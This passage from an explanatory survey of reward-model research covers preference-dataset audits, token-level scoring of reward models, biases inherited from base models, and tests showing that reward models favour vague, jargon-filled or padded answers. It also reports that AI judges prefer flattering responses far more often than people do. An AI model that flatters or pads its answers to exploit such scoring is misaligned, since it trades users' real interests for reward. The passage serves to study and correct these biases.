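GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the two responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the team drops the feature if the results don't match the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features pass this check in a typical dataset. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when both responses have the same number of words.

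The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
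| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit comments | Definitive answer without qualifications | +8 |

Some preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, appear in almost every dataset, but others reverse from one dataset to another. Anthropic's workers favoured replies that deflected unethical requests, while Arena's visitors voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. Flippant jokes helped a response on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked a critical stance, while Community Alignment's participants disliked one. Developers often mix such datasets, and the opposing preferences may cancel out or affect the policy in ways the developers didn't intend.

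Community Alignment's participants tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that participants seemed to reject the responses for bringing up sustainability when the prompt had nothing to do with it. A reward model trained on these choices might also penalise responses that discuss sustainability when a user asks about it.

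The features predicted choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings probably don't show whether an answer is right. The method would therefore miss a preference for confident errors. The features do resemble the reasons people give for their choices. In Community Alignment, 60% of participants' written explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

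### Changing the labels behind one feature

In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often written unsafe content, which the visitor chose. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. They tested on safety questions with one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. A reward model trained without the reversals scored 8.9% because it had learned to favour the unsafe responses. With 1,000 reversals, the score was 46.2%, and accuracy on other subjects didn't change significantly.

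Wang and colleagues reversed labels that went against their reward models' predictions, which risks overruling raters who were right. Movva and colleagues selected labels by content, so a developer can read the description and decide whether to overrule the raters. Doing so would still overrule these visitors, who probably weren't mistaken about which response they preferred.

The same reversals also changed Arena's ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and 16 of 30 systems moved by at least 50.

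Readable features also allow limited personalisation. In Community Alignment, participants differed most about lists. Most preferred them, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting only this feature for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by about 1%. The gain is small, but this adjustment leaves each user's political views out of the score.

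### Scoring every one-word answer

An audit of the choices can't find preferences that enter the reward model some other way. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined the scores directly. They gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's open language model Gemma 2.

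Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to "LOVE" and "felicity", while the one built on Llama put "freedom" first. The lowest-scoring items were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama-based model. Both ranked some words for minority groups very low, including "homosexuals" in the Llama-based model. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety data, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves.

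All ten rankings were positively correlated but varied considerably. Reward models with similar positions on RewardBench, the public test, tended to rank tokens similarly. The base model seemed to explain some of the remaining differences.

The wording of the question mattered too. Many tokens scored badly on both the positive question and the one asking for the worst thing ever. A few scored well on both, such as "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for realising that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. If the scores measured only how good something is, the negative question would have reversed the ranking. On the positive question, the scores separated positive words from one another more sharply than negative ones. On the negative question, they separated negative words more sharply on average, though only five of the ten models showed this reversal.

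Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses. With two responses, picking the worse one also identifies the better one, so the wording could matter only by changing what raters pay attention to. Their audit did not test this with raters.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After correcting for how positive each word is, the effect was still significant in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing. A reward model starts from a language model that has learned which words are common, and some of that may carry over into its scores, which are supposed to measure quality.

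One-word answers are very different from a chatbot's usual output, and Movva and colleagues question whether the results apply to ordinary prompts. Christian and colleagues report similar biases in longer strings, but they found those strings by automatically searching for extreme scores.

### Values from before the preference data

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up the contrast between love and freedom with 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists sort into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). For positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

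The difference was moderate, and both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The same difference appeared in the language models themselves, both before and after instruction tuning. To measure it, the team borrowed the idea behind direct preference optimisation, that the logarithm of one model's probability divided by another's acts as a score. The score then shows what a reward model would have to favour to turn Gemma into Llama. But the raw score can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it:

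weighted score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability of writing the token and q is Llama's. Suppose Llama is three times as likely as Gemma to answer with one word, at 60% against 20%. The raw score is 1.1 and the weighted score is 0.44. If another token's probability rises from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand, the raw score is 4.6 but the weighted score is only 0.00002.

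"Freedom" had the highest weighted score of all tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. In all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

The team then trained its own reward models from both families, using identical data and settings, and varied the source and amount of the data. They describe the inherited difference as "surprisingly durable". That is plausible, because raters rarely compare anything like "Love" with "Freedom", and the base model's features determine any scores that the raters' choices don't.

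### Changing one feature at a time

Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that response length correlates with the choices recorded in preference datasets. As with Arena's votes, the correlation doesn't show whether raters want length itself or what longer responses tend to contain.

A reward model can confuse the two. Suppose raters care only about whether a response includes a certain fact, and pick the one that has it 75% of the time. The longer response has the fact in 80% of pairs and the shorter one has it in the rest. The longer response then wins

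0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%

of the time. A reward model that can't detect the fact can still learn to score the longer response 0.62 higher. If someone then pads a response with empty words, the reward model gives the padded version a 65% chance of winning, although it contains nothing these raters want. The original choices don't reveal the error unless someone has recorded which responses contain the fact. The padded pair does, because only the length has changed.

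In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers designed to differ in length, use of lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. In one example of jargon, a sentence about healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

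They used 100 questions for each feature and had three people judge each pair. They then compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

- With vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. They scored the vague or technical version higher far more often than people chose it.
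- With lists, they disagreed on only about 15%, because people liked lists too.
- With flattery, they disagreed on about 41%, even though the reward models and people favoured the flattering version at similar rates. Matching rates can hide disagreement, because two judges who each choose flattery half the time, but on unrelated pairs, still disagree half the time.

Language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

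Some of the biases were already present in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. A 54.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18, but a reward model that adds 0.18 for jargon will always score the response with jargon higher if the two are otherwise equal. The audit counts only which version scores higher, so a small bias can produce a high count, though even a small bias matters in best-of-N sampling.

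The edits can change more than the intended feature. In the published example for length, the wordier answer about exercise also contains more information, because it adds a recommended duration and mentions cortisol. The test covers only single questions in English, and 100 pairs give only rough percentages. Still, the results for vagueness and jargon are too large to be explained by sampling error.

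### Does accuracy show that the right thing was learned?

Developers usually test a reward model on choices they kept out of training. Those choices come from the same raters and the same kinds of responses as the training data, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. In the example above, the reward model that uses only length predicts 65% of new choices, while a perfect detector of the fact predicts 75%. A score of 65% would give a developer no reason to suspect that the model had learned nothing about facts.

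A reward model can become more accurate by better recognising what workers wanted or by copying their shortcuts. The features that Oprea and Bâra added to their reward models, such as length and toxicity, may help with either.

A test with known right answers avoids part of this problem. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In most of the test, a reward model has to score the one good response above three others. Movva and colleagues took their safety questions from this test.

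Programs check some responses, for example to see whether they avoid the letter "u" as instructed. For factual questions, two language models have to agree on which responses are accurate. A separate part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

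The table gives some of the paper's scores, which date from mid-2025.

| Model | Average | Facts | Exact instructions | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | 75.8 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 |

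Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The change from pairs to one right response against three wrong ones probably explains part of the drop. A reward model that picks the right response in 90% of pairs would pick it over three wrong ones only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

### Accuracy and the finished policy

Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. They had a language model write 16 responses to each question in a set, mostly on maths, code and general knowledge, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores on an earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also correlated with gains from best-of-N sampling in maths and code.

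The result was different for reinforcement learning, where the team trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Poor reward models produced worse policies. But among reward models from the policy's own model family that were trained on similar prompts, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. These policies scored close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimisation achieved on the same data.

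Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly when used to train a policy. The policy was significantly worse if the reward model came from a different family of language models or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the top-ranked one. Eight of their 18 best reward models had also gone through the preference data twice, which calls into question the habit of going through it only once.

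Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Under a KL penalty, changing these gaps changes the policy even when the order of the scores stays the same. Malik and colleagues cite research that found that both accuracy and the spread of scores across a policy's responses affect reinforcement learning.

These experiments also tested the policies on benchmark tasks, most of which have right answers. The results are weaker evidence of whether people would like the responses, which is what the reward model was supposed to learn from the raters' choices.

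### Removing a bias, and what it costs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases by adding new comparisons to the training data. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, so that the feature appeared more often in rejected responses. The reward model then learned to score the original chosen response above the altered one. They also added ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too artificial.

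The table shows how much the correction changed the reward models' rate of disagreement with people, in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so the corrected models still disagreed with the majority on about a third of the pairs. The method worsened results for lists and flattery because it treats the feature as a fault, but the reward models hadn't favoured either more than people did. A developer therefore needs human judgments of edited pairs before deciding what to correct, in addition to GPT-4o to help write the new examples.

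Bharadwaj and colleagues mention other approaches, such as separating an unwanted feature from the rest of the score inside the network. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes SARM, a reward model with readable features built in. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy, and another to structured calculation and programming. These features let a developer inspect the reward model itself, not just its training data. In Malik and colleagues' table, a 4-billion-parameter SARM model scores 73.8, close to several ordinary reward models twice its size, so readable features don't seem to require a large loss of accuracy. However, GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions, and a short description may leave out part of what a feature responds to.

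Correcting the biases hardly changed the reward models' average score on the original RewardBench. Bharadwaj and colleagues count this as a success because the correction barely reduced general quality. But a developer who looked only at that score could not have told the biased reward models from the corrected ones.
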